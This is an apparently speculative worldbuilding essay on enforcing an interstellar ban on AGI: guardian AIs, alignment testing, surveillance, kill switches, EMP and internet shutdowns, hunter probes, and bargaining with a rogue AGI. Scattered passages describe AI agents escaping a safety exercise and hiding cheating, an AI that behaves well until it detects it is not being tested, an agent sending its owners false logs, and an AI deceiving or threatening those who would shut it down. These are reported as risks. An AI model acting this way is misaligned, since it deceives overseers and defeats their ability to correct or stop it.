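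Updates matter more for AGI than for the dangers Forethought considers. Forethought expects scientists to identify the possible galactic disasters before settlement begins, so guards would rarely need new warnings. But new ways to build AGI could keep appearing for centuries. Warnings from other star systems would arrive years or decades late, so each guard would have to look for new methods itself. The guards would become the society's best AGI researchers, and their files would be the most useful thing a developer could steal.

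### Keeping one goal for millions of years

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) argues that AGI would make it feasible for an institution to pursue almost any goal for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. One such goal is a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction, which closely resembles a guardian's job. Human institutions have to teach a ban to every new generation, but an AGI doesn't age. Its makers could preserve its whole mind, which could then answer questions that no written law covers.

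Computers can prevent accidental changes to that mind by storing several copies of the same data and correcting any copy that disagrees with the majority. If each copy of a bit has a 1% chance of changing before the next check, the majority of three copies is wrong about 1 time in 3,400. With 21 copies, it is wrong about 1 time in 30 quadrillion, and better error-correcting codes give similar reliability with much less storage. The calculation assumes that errors are independent, so the institution also needs to keep copies in different places, because one meteorite could destroy every copy in a data centre. This part of the argument is solid, but error correction preserves a badly chosen goal just as reliably as a good one.

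Perfect storage isn't enough, because a working AGI has to learn. If its values are mixed with the rest of its knowledge, as human values seem to be, experience might gradually change them. Finnveden and colleagues suggest frequently resetting the AGIs to a thoroughly tested state. For a difficult decision, the institution would start a fresh copy of the original mind, explain the situation and ask for a judgement. Copies that had learned little would supervise those that had learned a lot.

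Resets would work well for a guard that inspects the same kind of chip every day. But to recognise a new kind of AGI project, the original mind might first have to learn 300 years of science, which could also change its values. The institution could explain the facts to several copies in different ways and compare their answers. It could also halt technological progress so that nothing unfamiliar came up, but that would be hard to reconcile with a society that has advanced in every technology except AGI.

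Majority votes among copies can remove random mistakes. If each of 21 copies independently has a 10% chance of misjudging a case, the majority is wrong only about 1 time in 740,000. But copies of one mind are especially likely to share a blind spot. If there is also a 1% chance that the case misleads every copy in the same way, the chance of a wrong verdict rises to about 1%, and adding more copies cannot bring it below that.

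The institution also has to survive opponents. Finnveden and colleagues assume it begins with uncontested military and economic dominance. Its own AGIs could then do all essential work, so neither a strike nor an army mutiny could bring it down. The institution could even assign an AGI to watch each person. In 2022, renting chips about as fast as a human brain or faster cost around $10 an hour, or $88,000 a year. If the price of computation fell sixfold every decade, the slowest rate the paper cites, watching each person would cost about $400 a year after 30 years. Finnveden and colleagues think this much surveillance is far more than necessary, as long as nobody can build comparable weapons or leave for places the institution doesn't control.

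A guardian that arrived with the first settlers would gain dominance easily, because a new colony has few people and little industry. In a colony already 60 years old, the guardian would have to take power from a government with its own weapons, and neither the storage nor the voting helps with that.

### Giving an AGI the right goal

Using one AGI to prevent others depends on whether engineers can reliably give it the goal they intend. Finnveden and colleagues wrote in 2023 that nobody yet knew how to do this. The OpenAI agents that escaped from a safety exercise and tried to hide their cheating suggest that engineers still can't do it reliably.

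A guardian AGI may be easier to align than most AGIs. Finnveden and colleagues think human-level ability is enough for a lasting institution, so the guardian's makers don't have to control an AGI far cleverer than themselves. A dominant institution can also use slow, expensive safety methods, because it can stop competitors from running faster, less safe systems. And a guardian that misjudges a few borderline cases can still be useful if it stops every blatant breach.

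*Nanny AI* reports that Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon think making a safe nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems involved in making a friendly superintelligence. Goertzel rejected a similar objection, arguing that preserving an AI's goals while it radically improves itself is much harder than building one that is not allowed to improve itself that way. That seems right, but a nanny that never rewrites itself can still misunderstand its instructions. Goertzel's reply is a weaker defense of the nightwatchman, because the nightwatchman has to be a superintelligence.

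Engineers could test the guard's loyalty by putting copies of it through thousands of simulated emergencies, but a disloyal AGI might behave well until it saw something the testers couldn't fake, such as the factors of an enormous number. Reading its internal computations might reveal the plan. Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that a patient institution could eventually build AGIs transparent enough for this. They also assume that the testers are usually at least as capable as the AGI they test, which is reasonable when AGIs test their own copies, but not when people test a superintelligence.

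The engineers would need AGIs to practise on, too. If they built 20 experimental AGIs and each had a 1% chance of escaping, the chance of at least one escape would be 18%. A society with a complete ban would avoid that risk.

A reader of the forum version of Forethought's essay suggested expanding in stages inside the solar system, giving people ten times more resources at each stage to see what goes wrong. The society could test its guards in the same way while their makers were only hours away by radio. But if 1,000 guards worked for 100 years without a failure, the society could be 95% confident only that a guard's yearly chance of failure was below about 1 in 33,000. It needs a chance of 1 in 7.8 million, which is more than 200 times lower than the trial could demonstrate.

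The society would therefore need some kind of proof as well as a good record. Forethought thinks people will probably be able to build provably secure AI systems with precisely limited powers one day. Without strong guarantees that the nightwatchman would enforce only its narrow code, Forethought "would probably oppose it."

### One flaw in every system

If all the guards are identical, a single bug could affect every colony at once, and each faulty guard would already be the strongest power in its system. Forethought suggests that different teams could design very different guards to enforce the same rules. But using more designs raises the chance that at least one is seriously flawed. The table assumes that each design independently has a 1% chance of a serious hidden flaw and that the society divides its 260 systems equally among the designs.

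| Number of designs | Chance that at least one system has a faulty guard | Chance that every guard is faulty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 2% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 9.6% | practically zero |
| 260 | 93% | practically zero |

The average number of faulty guards is 2.6 in every row, so variety only changes how the failures are grouped. If one rogue AGI could destroy everyone, the society should use one design and check it obsessively. If defenders have the advantage between stars, ten designs are probably better, because one flaw would then cost the society 26 systems instead of all 260. (The real benefit would be smaller, since engineers who read the same textbooks make some of the same mistakes.)

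The society could instead put two different guards in each system and let each block the other. Both designs would be faulty only 1 time in 10,000. But neither guard would have the lasting superiority that Forethought's plan requires, and a serious disagreement could turn into a war in an inhabited system.

Guards that are perfect copies with the same goal might also come into conflict, because they would have different information about their surroundings. *Would the need for control limit a superintelligent rational agent's expansion*, another question on Codidact, raises this problem for a superintelligent "Ruler" that needs agents to run distant star systems. Any agent intelligent enough for the job could also create a more intelligent rival. The question suggests that a rational Ruler would by default stay at home and stop everyone else from leaving. A guardian that reasoned this way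 would prevent AGI in other star systems, but only by keeping the society from becoming interstellar.

Finnveden and colleagues are more optimistic. They think each expedition could stay true to the original values, and that rules fixed in advance could settle any differences when separated branches met. This again works only if engineers gave the first copy the right goal.

### Bad rules and wide surveillance

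Forethought accepts that the nightwatchman would create lock-in, a state in which some feature of society can no longer be changed for a very long time. Its rules could block moral and social progress if they were too broad and too hard to change, but somebody would find a way around them if they were too narrow or too easy to change.

For example, if the founders overlooked hard medical cases when they defined AGI, the guards might still treat gene-edited adults as illegal AGIs centuries later. Founders may also write their own interests into the rules. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* objects that the future described in *AI 2040* and its space supplement would turn the pre-AGI distribution of wealth into permanent property rights over cosmic resources.

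Forethought replies that people should reflect carefully before they settle on a final code, and that the nightwatchman may be close to the least lock-in that can prevent catastrophe. It contrasts the nightwatchman with a single wise AI that makes all the important decisions in each star system. The guards could also switch themselves off once galaxies had drifted too far apart for a disaster to spread between them. This would not help a ban on AGI, because colonists could start building AGI as soon as the guards were off.

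Finnveden and colleagues point out that an institution could resist every change except those from approved sources, such as a democratic vote. But developers could target the channel used for legitimate changes. Light delay would keep a distant guard from quickly checking a suspicious order. Encryption could show which office sent the order, but not whether officials sent it willingly, and an enemy could jam the signal. A cautious design might accept stricter rules quickly and wait for several separate confirmations before relaxing any.

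Surveillance would have to be widespread, and Forethought admits that this is incompatible with some ideas of freedom and privacy. Forethought suggests strict monitoring for dangers that could destroy a galaxy and much looser monitoring for tax evasion. A ban on AGI would need strict monitoring even in ordinary offices and perhaps homes.

Automating surveillance could make it less intrusive. *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, by Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, describes a network of software agents that would reveal nothing to people unless it detected one of a few agreed warning signs. The paper cites Thinthread, an early experiment at the US National Security Agency, which kept data about individuals encrypted unless a judge found probable cause to suspect a serious crime. The agency cancelled Thinthread just before the attacks of 11 September 2001, and eventually replaced it with a similar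 system that lacked those protections. Making an AGI guard impossible to modify would prevent such a change, but it would also prevent anyone from correcting the guard's mistakes.

### Narrow AI that only watches

A guard may not need to be an AGI at all. *Narrow AI Nanny* argues that a superintelligent nanny would bring back all the control problems it was supposed to solve. Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019), in *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, describe four levels of nanny:

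- a surveillance network with little intelligence of its own
- a system with vast knowledge but limited reasoning, or a fast brain emulation that rules as an "AI king"
- a police force of many narrow AIs
- Goertzel's nanny, which is more intelligent than people

Only the surveillance network and the narrow police fit easily within a complete ban, since a capable brain emulation is an AGI. The simplest such system would read power meters, track chip shipments and alert human inspectors when something looked wrong. It would need no weapons or goals of its own, so a fault would usually result in a missed project or an unnecessary inspection rather than an attempt to seize power.

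False alarms could still be a serious problem. Suppose a colony has 1 million computing sites, the system wrongly reports 0.1% of them each year, and someone seriously tries to build an AGI once a century. Inspectors would make 1,000 unnecessary visits a year, or 100,000 for every real project. They could manage about three visits a day, but after a few decades they might stop taking the alarms seriously.

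The alarms also go to the same people who might change sides. A developer can bribe whoever maintains the sensors, even though it can't bribe a narrow AI. *Narrow AI Nanny* therefore discusses how narrow AI could give its owner decisive superiority over everyone else, and how the owner could then use it to control the whole world. In an interstellar society, someone would have to solve both problems separately in each star system.

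A watcher that can recognize only existing methods of building AGI would miss new ones, but one that could understand any possible design might itself be close to an AGI. Turchin and colleagues discuss a similar difficulty with the engineer Eric Drexler's proposal to use many narrow but very powerful AI services in place of one AGI. Such services could provide the surveillance, but tools are often more efficient when they can act on their own, so their owners would be tempted to turn them into agents. The society would have to limit its watchers and accept that they would sometimes miss a breach.

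### AGIs that check one another

Peterson and colleagues would rather have many AGIs than one guardian. They compare the search for a perfectly benevolent superintelligence to the old political question of who should rule, and argue that it is wiser to ask whether anyone has to rule alone. In their view, civilisation is fairly safe because its members have different aims and none can dominate the rest. They want the same to be true of AGIs, with many owners deploying them at about the same time.

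In *The Transparent Society* (1998), the science-fiction author David Brin made the related proposal that ordinary people watch the authorities as closely as the authorities watch them. Peterson and colleagues think this could limit abuses but would destroy privacy. To guard against dangerous nanotechnology, they propose machines that watch one another and act immediately against any that malfunction. A colony could apply the same method to AGIs by giving several from different makers the right to inspect each other. Turchin and colleagues note that such a network could stop a rogue AI if the network's combined intelligence was much greater than the rogue's.

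This arrangement suits the poster's many competing groups, but it means giving up on preventing AGI. At best it would prevent unauthorised AGIs, or stop any single AGI from taking over. Each of the 260 systems would need at least two AGIs, and probably more.

A balance between AGIs might also be unstable. The group that finished its AGI first could attack before the others were ready, and the others would know this. Peterson and colleagues see no simple answer to the equivalent problem in their nanotechnology plan. Later, small differences in growth could upset the balance. If two AGIs start with equal resources, and one grows by 30% a year and the other by 25%, the first is about 50 times larger after a century. Weaker AGIs could form an alliance against the strongest, but they could also join it. Turchin and colleagues warn that in a war between AIs, humanity could die or become a hostage.

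Checks and balances work among people partly because each side can understand what the other is doing. If the AGIs agreed that an inspection had gone well, human observers might be unable to tell whether it had.

### Civilisations outside the ban

A society without AGI could also meet one that has it. In *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the economist Wim Naudé argues that any advanced alien civilisation we meet is likely to be an AGI and would threaten humanity's survival. Naudé recommends the opposite of a ban, which is to develop AI faster as a precaution.

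Part of the argument comes from Cixin Liu's novel *The Dark Forest*, in which every civilisation stays hidden and destroys any other it finds, because nobody can be certain of a distant neighbour's intentions and a weak neighbour may suddenly become stronger. Naudé models this as a game in which doing nothing is worth zero to the aliens and destroying Earth has a positive value, since Earth can then never attack them, so their best choice is to strike first. Naudé also argues that resources are finite, so civilisations that expand early will take them from those that wait.

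The game's conclusion follows mostly from its payoffs, which include no benefit from trade and no penalty for attacking. Suppose instead that attacking reduces the attacker's payoff by k, and that survivors strike back with probability r and cause damage L. Attacking is then worthwhile only if its value is greater than k + rL. A society with 260 systems would be hard to wipe out in one blow, so r might be high. Naudé does mention that an attacker might hesitate for fear of revealing its own position.

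Distance also makes the danger less urgent. Naudé cites an estimate of 36 communicating civilisations in the Milky Way. If they are scattered at random over a disc 100,000 light-years across, the nearest would typically be more than 7,000 light-years away, and a ship at 20% of light speed would take over 35,000 years to arrive. Finnveden and colleagues cite models in which humanity probably won't see another civilisation for billions of years. The threat is a good reason to doubt a permanent ban but a weak reason to doubt one for the next 300 years, unless the writer uses the poster's option of similar aliens and puts them nearby.

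Human outsiders may be a more immediate problem, because guardians can stop new departures but can't recall groups that have already left. A group that left 200 years before the ban, at a tenth of light speed, would be 20 light-years away when the ban began and might have had an AGI for generations.

A guardian might not be enough to defend the society, either. If its makers had capped its intelligence for safety, it could lose to an outside superintelligence with no such cap. The society could store a more powerful design for emergencies. A slow hostile fleet would give decades of warning, perhaps enough to develop an AGI from preserved research. Missiles travelling close to the speed of light would give far less, so the society would have to finish the design beforehand and risk someone stealing it.

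An alien AGI might attack by broadcast instead of sending ships or missiles. Naudé describes a broadcast containing a program that takes over the computers of whoever downloads and runs it. A society that let nobody run unknown programs, or that had only weak computers, would be safer from this attack than one with many developers looking for a shortcut to AGI.

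## Destroying an AGI that already exists

The chance of destroying an existing AGI depends mostly on how far it has spread. The table gives rough estimates for a software AGI.

| How far it has spread | What the enforcer must destroy | Time available | What people lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| One site | The site's computers and backups | Minutes to hours | One data centre |
| A planet's networks | Every machine that holds a copy | Days to weeks | Communications, perhaps electricity |
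| A star system | Hidden computers and factories on many worlds | Years | Perhaps the whole colony |
| Other stars | Every escaping ship and every copy sent by radio | Decades for ships, none for radio | Possibly other colonies |

A brain grown from living tissue can't copy itself, so it would probably never get past the first row. It would die within minutes if someone cut off its oxygen.

### One site

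Michael Vermeer of RAND, an American research organisation, says in USA Today's *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet* that shutting down an AI in a single building "could be trivially easy". Someone could cut the power or disconnect the network.

Even so, the shutdown might fail. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a medium-sized firm adapts an AI agent for hacking and runs it on rented computers. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals, and creates unlisted passwords for itself. It also sends its owners false logs, so they notice nothing. The company that made the underlying model can't switch the agent off because it doesn't control the rented computers.

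Cutting the electricity might not work either. Colgan and colleagues note that backup power kept data centres running when two recent events cut them off from the grid. They also conclude that American officials could not lawfully cut an AI's power at short notice. A capable AI could also deceive or threaten the people who would order the shutdown. An interstellar society could avoid some of these problems by authorising inspectors in advance to cut the power and giving them a switch that also disables the generators.

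The enforcer has very little time. If an AGI takes up one terabyte, as assumed earlier, it can send a complete copy of itself over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection in about 13 minutes. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), OpenAI has an AI monitor that alerts staff when an agent seems to be acting dangerously. The staff must pause the agent unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. In that time, the AGI could send out two copies of itself. If the law limited the site's outgoing connection to 250 kilobits per second, sending one copy would take about a year.

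The monitor also has to detect the attack. Axios reports that Anthropic tested its own monitoring against 40 simulated attacks, running each one ten times. Half of the attacks were never caught, and only eight were caught reliably.

A shutdown can target anything from one chip to a whole data centre, and Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) point out in *AI Kill Switches* that broader action causes more disruption. With an AGI, the enforcer should probably destroy the whole site anyway, because losing a data centre is much less harmful than letting a copy escape.

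### A planet's networks

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines what the United States could do about a hostile AI that had spread around the world. It covers three measures that might work globally and that one country might be able to take alone at short notice: nuclear electromagnetic pulses, an internet shutdown, and software that attacks the AI.

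A nuclear weapon that explodes high above the ground produces a burst of radio energy, which induces high voltages in wires and can destroy the electronics attached to them. The pulse's electric field peaks at about 50,000 volts per metre, enough to put 500 volts across a one-centimetre antenna. A larger bomb hardly raises this peak. A metal-clad building without windows cuts the field to about a tenth, so a data centre may survive a pulse that ruins the power grid around it.

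One explosion can affect more than a million square kilometres, but the field exceeds 75% of its peak over only about 100,000. Covering a tenth of Earth's land at that strength would therefore take about 150 explosions, and covering all of it would take 1,500. The explosions would also have to be spaced out to let the atmosphere recover, though the length of the gap needed is unknown.

Vermeer lists four assumptions that must all hold for the pulses to be worthwhile:

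- They damage enough of the electronics the AI needs.
- The attacker has enough suitable bombs and missiles.
- They hurt the AI more than they hurt people's ability to fight it.
- Other nuclear powers don't mistake the attack for the start of a war and retaliate.

No one can check the first without setting off a real pulse. The third fails if the AI can recover from backups or has shielded robots, and people would then have wrecked their own power and communications for nothing.

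A colony might find this option slightly easier. If all its towns lie within a million square kilometres, ten explosions would cover them, and a colony with one government need not fear nuclear retaliation. But the pulse forms in a planet's upper atmosphere, so this method wouldn't work on an airless moon. If colonists depend on machines for air, a successful pulse could kill them all.

An internet shutdown would slow the AI's spread and stop its copies from coordinating. Vermeer considers three ways to do it. The first is to make the largest network companies withdraw the routes they announce to other networks, so that routers can no longer direct data to its destination. The second is to disable the 13 root servers of the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run these servers, nine of them based in the United States. The third is to disconnect undersea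 cables and the buildings where networks meet.

Each method has a weakness. Many of the largest network companies are outside the United States, and a clever AI might set up its own routes. Local copies of the address system would keep most of the internet working for about a day, and the AI could use numerical addresses directly. There are over 1,000 exchange buildings and 600 active or planned undersea cables, as well as satellites and private links. Disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchanges and some key cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but some would still get through. Even a complete shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to find and remove every copy without using the internet.

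The third measure is to fight the AI with software. One type, which Vermeer's colleague Edward Geist calls digital vermin, would copy itself onto as many computers as possible and use up their processing power, leaving less for the AI. The other type, hunter/killer AI, would break into the computers the AI has infected and delete it.

If the AI has 10 million copies and that number doubles every day, the hunters must delete more than half of the copies each day to make progress. If they delete 60%, the number falls by a fifth each day and deleting them all takes 72 days. If they delete 90%, it takes ten days. Hunters might manage this because they could have whole data centres to themselves, while the AI has to steal its computing power. But they can't reach copies on computers that are switched off.

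Vermeer thinks software is the most promising of the three, though still highly speculative. Hunter programs clever enough to beat the AI may be too independent for people to control. A complete ban on AGI may also forbid them, since a program that can outwit an AGI on millions of different machines could easily be one itself.

Vermeer concludes that none of these measures is likely to be reliable, even in combination, so governments should plan together beforehand and focus on prevention. If they know which computers an AI is using, cutting the power to those computers would be better than a nuclear pulse.

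### Deciding whom to attack

An enforcer also has to know that it is dealing with an AGI. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise called Robot Insurgency. Participants, among them current and former US officials, played the president's senior security advisers. They first learned that a huge cyberattack from an unknown source had taken over vehicles, robots and power systems and killed 26 people in Los Angeles. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack and were now spreading worldwide and taking over factories.

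The participants' choices depended mainly on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they wanted to deter or pre-empt further Chinese action, for example around Taiwan. If a rogue AI had launched it, they wanted China's help to lock down networks quickly. They thought it would be very hard to do both. They considered more modest steps worth taking in either case, such as protecting vital infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised.

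In the second half, every group wanted to counterattack, but none knew how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one data centre to electromagnetic pulses. Some participants thought civilians should perhaps destroy dangerous machines, while others feared civilians would destroy equipment everyone needed. One group realised it might have no trustworthy way to communicate, because the AI had probably compromised the telephone and data networks.

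Four short exercises can't show which response would work, but identifying an attacker would be harder across interstellar distances. A government 10 light-years away would see an attack ten years late and wait another 20 years for a reply to any question it sent. The attacker could be an AGI posing as a rebel colony, or rebels could blame their own attack on an AGI that did not exist.

### A whole star system

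If the AGI has reached other planets and moons, the enforcer has to search an enormous number of places. The Sun's main asteroid belt alone contains more than a million asteroids over a kilometre wide. Inspecting them would take 10,000 ships about two years if each ship inspected one asteroid a week. The ships would also have to leave a sensor on each asteroid, or the AGI could return once they had gone. Beyond the planets there may be a trillion comets, which no fleet could search one by one.

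The AGI would keep building in the meantime. Suppose it starts with one hidden factory that can copy itself in a year, and each copy does the same. After ten years there are 1,024 factories. An enforcer that can find and destroy 1,000 a year has to start before then, because from that point the AGI builds more than 1,000 a year. Doubling the fleet would give the enforcer only one more year to start.

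If an enforcer can't find the factories, destroying the whole planet to eliminate them would take far too much energy. Blowing apart an Earth-sized planet takes about 2.5 × 10³² joules, which is the Sun's output for just over a week. A colony that uses 10 trillion watts would need about 800 billion years to supply that much.

Evacuating the people first is no easier. A colony of 10 million would need 100,000 starships if each carried 100 people. If each ship weighed 1,000 tonnes, accelerating them all to a tenth of light speed would take the colony's full energy supply for more than 140,000 years. Any of the ships might also carry a copy of the AGI.

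Quarantine is more realistic, at least if interstellar war favours defenders. The neighbours would refuse all transmissions from the system and try to destroy any ship that left. But they would be abandoning the colonists, who may be the AGI's prisoners.

### Catching a ship

Suppose an AGI escapes on a ship at speed v₁, and a hunter follows h years later at a higher speed v₂. After the hunter has travelled for t years, it has covered a distance of v₂t, and the fugitive has covered v₁(h + t). The hunter catches up when the two are equal, so

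t = h × v₁ / (v₂ − v₁).

The table assumes that the fugitive has a ten-year head start.

| Fugitive's speed | Hunter's speed | Length of chase | Distance from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of light speed | 20% | 10 years | 2 light-years |
| 10% | 15% | 20 years | 3 light-years |
| 10% | 11% | 100 years | 11 light-years |
| 50% | 60% | 50 years | 30 light-years |

The last two chases would probably be pointless, because the fugitive could stop at a nearer star and begin building long before the hunter caught it. To intercept the fugitive before it reaches a star at distance D, the hunter must leave within D/v₁ − D/v₂ years of the fugitive's departure. For a star 10 light-years away, the hunter has 50 years to leave if the fugitive travels at 10% of light speed and the hunter at 20%, but only about three years if they travel at 50% and 60%.

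The hunter has an advantage because it can crash into the fugitive instead of braking. This lets it go twice as fast with the same engine and the same share of fuel. In the first chase in the table, the hunter closes at about 30,000 kilometres per second, and each gram that hits the fugitive releases as much energy as 100 tonnes of TNT.

But the enforcer has to find the AGI's ship, which is small, dark and cold when its engine is off. A sideways push of one kilometre per second would put the ship off its original course by about twice the distance between the Earth and the Sun after ten years. Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, doubts that one probe could easily catch another between stars. The AGI could also send several ships. If it sends ten and the enforcer has a 90% chance of catching each, the chance of catching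 them all is about 35%.

Nothing can catch a copy sent by radio. The enforcer can send a warning, but it will trail the copy by however long the enforcer took to notice the transmission. Colonies could therefore wait, say, ten years before running any large program they receive. This would protect them from any AGI that somebody discovered and reported within ten years of its transmission, as long as no colonist ran the program early.

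### Hunters that copy themselves

An enforcer without enough ships could send machines that build copies of themselves from asteroids. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) credits Carl Sagan and William Newman with suggesting in 1983 that some civilisations might build probes to prey on other self-replicating probes. Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, says that a self-replicating probe needs a sufficiently capable AI, which its makers must also keep from doing harm. The enforcer may therefore have to build the kind of AI it bans, as with hunter/killer software.

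Another difficulty is that self-replicating hunter probes may greatly reduce their prey without eradicating it. Forgan (2019), in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, simulated hunters and prey around 500 stars to see whether hunters could explain why nobody has found alien probes. Forgan's hunters can reproduce only by consuming other probes. When prey becomes scarce, the hunters die faster than they reproduce, which lets the prey recover. The number of prey therefore settles at d/b, where d is the rate at which hunters die and b is the rate at which they reproduce for each unit of prey available. With one set of Forgan's values, about 1,000 prey probes survive at each star, compared with 20,000 without hunters.

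Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, gave the hunters a second source of food by letting them use raw materials too. Leaving out a small term for mutation, their equations are

dx/dt = αx − βxy

dy/dt = δxy + (A − γ)y

where x is the number of prey probes and y the number of hunters. Prey reproduce at rate α, and β measures how quickly hunters destroy them. Hunters gain δxy from eating prey, reproduce at rate A using raw materials and die at rate γ. If A is greater than γ, the hunters multiply even when they find nothing to hunt. Eventually y exceeds α/β, and from then on the prey can only decline. They die out, and the hunters keep growing exponentially for as long as they have materials.

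The enforcer therefore has two poor options. It can build hunters that live only on their prey, which leave survivors, or hunters that can live on anything, which destroy all the prey but fill the star system themselves. *A Less Terrifying Universe?* connects the fear of deadly probes with the Berserkers, killing machines in Fred Saberhagen's science-fiction novels. A society could end up with similar machines even if it built its hunters for a good reason.

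The obvious safeguard is a code that makes the hunters switch themselves off, but it has to work almost perfectly. If there are a million hunters and each has a 1 in 1 million chance of ignoring the code, the chance that at least one continues is 63%, and one is enough to start again. For a 90% chance that all of them stop, each must have less than about a 1 in 9.5 million chance of ignoring it.

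Deliberate tampering by the AGI may be a greater worry than copying errors in the hunter probes. Wiley repeats an argument by the physicist Frank Tipler that engineers could make probes check each new copy and refuse to activate a faulty one. Wiley adds that filling the galaxy with probes would take roughly 100 billion copies, while a human body makes 100,000 times as many cell divisions in a lifetime, often without developing cancer. This comparison suggests that accidental errors are manageable, but the AGI might alter the hunters' programs on purpose and could even change their list of targets.

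Hunters also can't overtake prey that spreads outwards at the same speed. In Wiley's model, they can cut off some areas while prey continues to expand in other directions. To stop every probe, the society would need to have hunters waiting at the stars ahead, and to keep them there in working order long after the last known AGI was gone.

### Proving that it is gone

Eradication also means destroying every stored copy, and copies are easy to hide. A one-terabyte AGI would fit on a memory card the size of a fingernail, which uses no power and gives off no heat in storage. Ordinary cards last for years or decades, but engineers have written data into glass that should survive for thousands of years. A stored copy can't restart itself, so something else has to start it, such as a timer, a robot, or a person curious or greedy enough to load it onto a computer.

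Smallpox shows how easily people can overlook something dangerous in storage. The World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980. In 2014, staff clearing out a US government laboratory in Maryland found forgotten vials from the 1950s, and two still contained live virus. An AGI would be harder to find than those vials, which nobody was trying to hide, because it would hide deliberately and have far more places to choose from.

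Searches that find nothing are evidence that no hidden copy exists, but weaker evidence than one might hope. Suppose an enforcer initially puts the chance of a hidden copy at 50%, and each search has a 90% chance of finding it if it exists. After one search finds nothing, the chance that a copy exists falls to about 9%, and after three independent searches to 0.1%. But if there is a 5% chance that any existing copy is somewhere no searcher can reach, the chance that one exists never falls below about 5%, however often the enforcer looks.

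If the AGI hid many copies, the enforcer can estimate how many are left by sending two teams to search without sharing information. Biologists count fish in a lake in a similar way. If one team finds 80 copies, the other finds 60, and 48 are on both lists, the total is probably about 80 × 60 / 48 = 100. Together the teams have found 92, so about eight are probably still hidden. The estimate is too low if some copies are especially well hidden from both teams, as is likely if the AGI planned ahead.

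Even if a search found every copy of the AGI, people would still know how to build another. If 200 engineers worked on the first AGI and each had a 2% chance of keeping private notes, there is a 98% chance that at least one of them kept some. Everyone else would have learned that an AGI can be built, and perhaps roughly what it took. The society would have to keep controlling powerful computers to block new projects and to prevent any dormant copy from running. Characters in a story can believe that the last AGI is dead, but their society should still be inspecting computers 300 years later.

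### Bargaining with it or leaving it alone

If the enforcer can't be sure of winning, it might do better to negotiate. Vermeer doesn't cover persuasion, deterrence or coercion, but says they are likely to be critical to any overall strategy. In the Robot Insurgency exercises, the AI did not communicate with anyone, and participants wanted to understand its motives better so they could try to talk to it.

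A society could offer an AGI things it might want, such as continued existence, computing power or a star system of its own. The forum post *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI* suggests that an early AGI might flee because it does not know how to build a more capable successor that shares its goals. Such an AGI would have its own reasons to fear new AGIs, so it might welcome a ban on creating them. However, the society would then depend on something like a guardian AGI that nobody had designed for that role.

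Whether a deal is possible depends on the balance of power. Suppose the AGI values victory at 1 and destruction at 0, and thinks it would win a fight with probability w. The society offers a deal worth D to the AGI and will keep its word with probability k. If it breaks its word, it destroys the AGI. The AGI gains by accepting only if

kD > w.

If the AGI has a 10% chance of winning a fight and a 50% chance of being betrayed after making a deal, the deal must be worth at least a fifth of total victory for the AGI to accept it. If its chance of winning rises to 60%, no deal is good enough, because a 50% chance of betrayal halves the expected value of even a deal worth as much as victory. The society should therefore bargain early and have a reputation for keeping promises. Shutting down every AGI on sight would help to deter developers, but it would also make an AGI less likely to trust the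 society's promises.

The AGI's promises are just as hard to trust. If it expects to be much stronger in 50 years, it can accept a deal now and break it then. To keep it from getting that strong, the society could make it accept limited hardware and regular inspections. *Environments for killing AIs*, another forum post, imagines several AIs that agree to limit how fast they improve themselves and join forces against any that breaks the agreement. This would require more AGIs, which the society wants to avoid.

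If the AGI has done no harm and makes no demands, attacking it might be more dangerous than leaving it alone. If an attack has a 5% chance of provoking a disaster, and leaving the AGI alone has a 0.1% chance of leading to one each year, then leaving it alone carries the lower total risk for about the first 51 years. After that, attacking would have been safer, provided the AGI has not grown harder to attack in the meantime. Harmless behaviour is also only weak evidence that the AGI's goals are harmless.

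Sparing an illegal AGI also encourages other developers. If the enforcer spares one in four because it seems peaceful, a developer's chance of losing its AGI falls by a quarter. The society could spare the AGI but still imprison its makers and confiscate everything they earned from it. That would still deter some developers, but not a religious group that only wanted the AGI to exist.

### Is it wrong to kill a mind?

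Under the poster's assumptions, an AGI may be conscious and may want to go on living. It did not choose to be created, and its makers were the ones who broke the law. Destroying it could then be as wrong as executing a child because the parents were forbidden to have one.

One reply is that an AGI need not be conscious, since a system might do all intellectual work without feeling anything. This may be true of some designs, but nobody has a reliable test for consciousness. The reply is least convincing for an accurate emulation of a human brain, which would love the same people as the original and presumably beg not to be destroyed.

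Another reply is self-defence. Most people think it is permissible to kill an attacker to save others, and many think so even if the attacker is not to blame, for example because a drug made them violent. That justifies destroying an AGI that is trying to take over a planet, but it is much harder to apply to one that is only potentially dangerous, because societies don't normally kill people for what they might do.

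Comparing numbers of lives does not settle the question either. Suppose an AGI has a 0.1% chance of killing a colony of 10 million people. Leaving it running then leads to 10,000 deaths on average, which seems to outweigh the death of one artificial mind. But if the AGI is running as a million copies and each copy counts as a person, destroying them kills 100 times as many people as it saves. The argument that deleting a copy made yesterday destroys only a day of experience applies only if another copy survives, and eradication deletes every copy.

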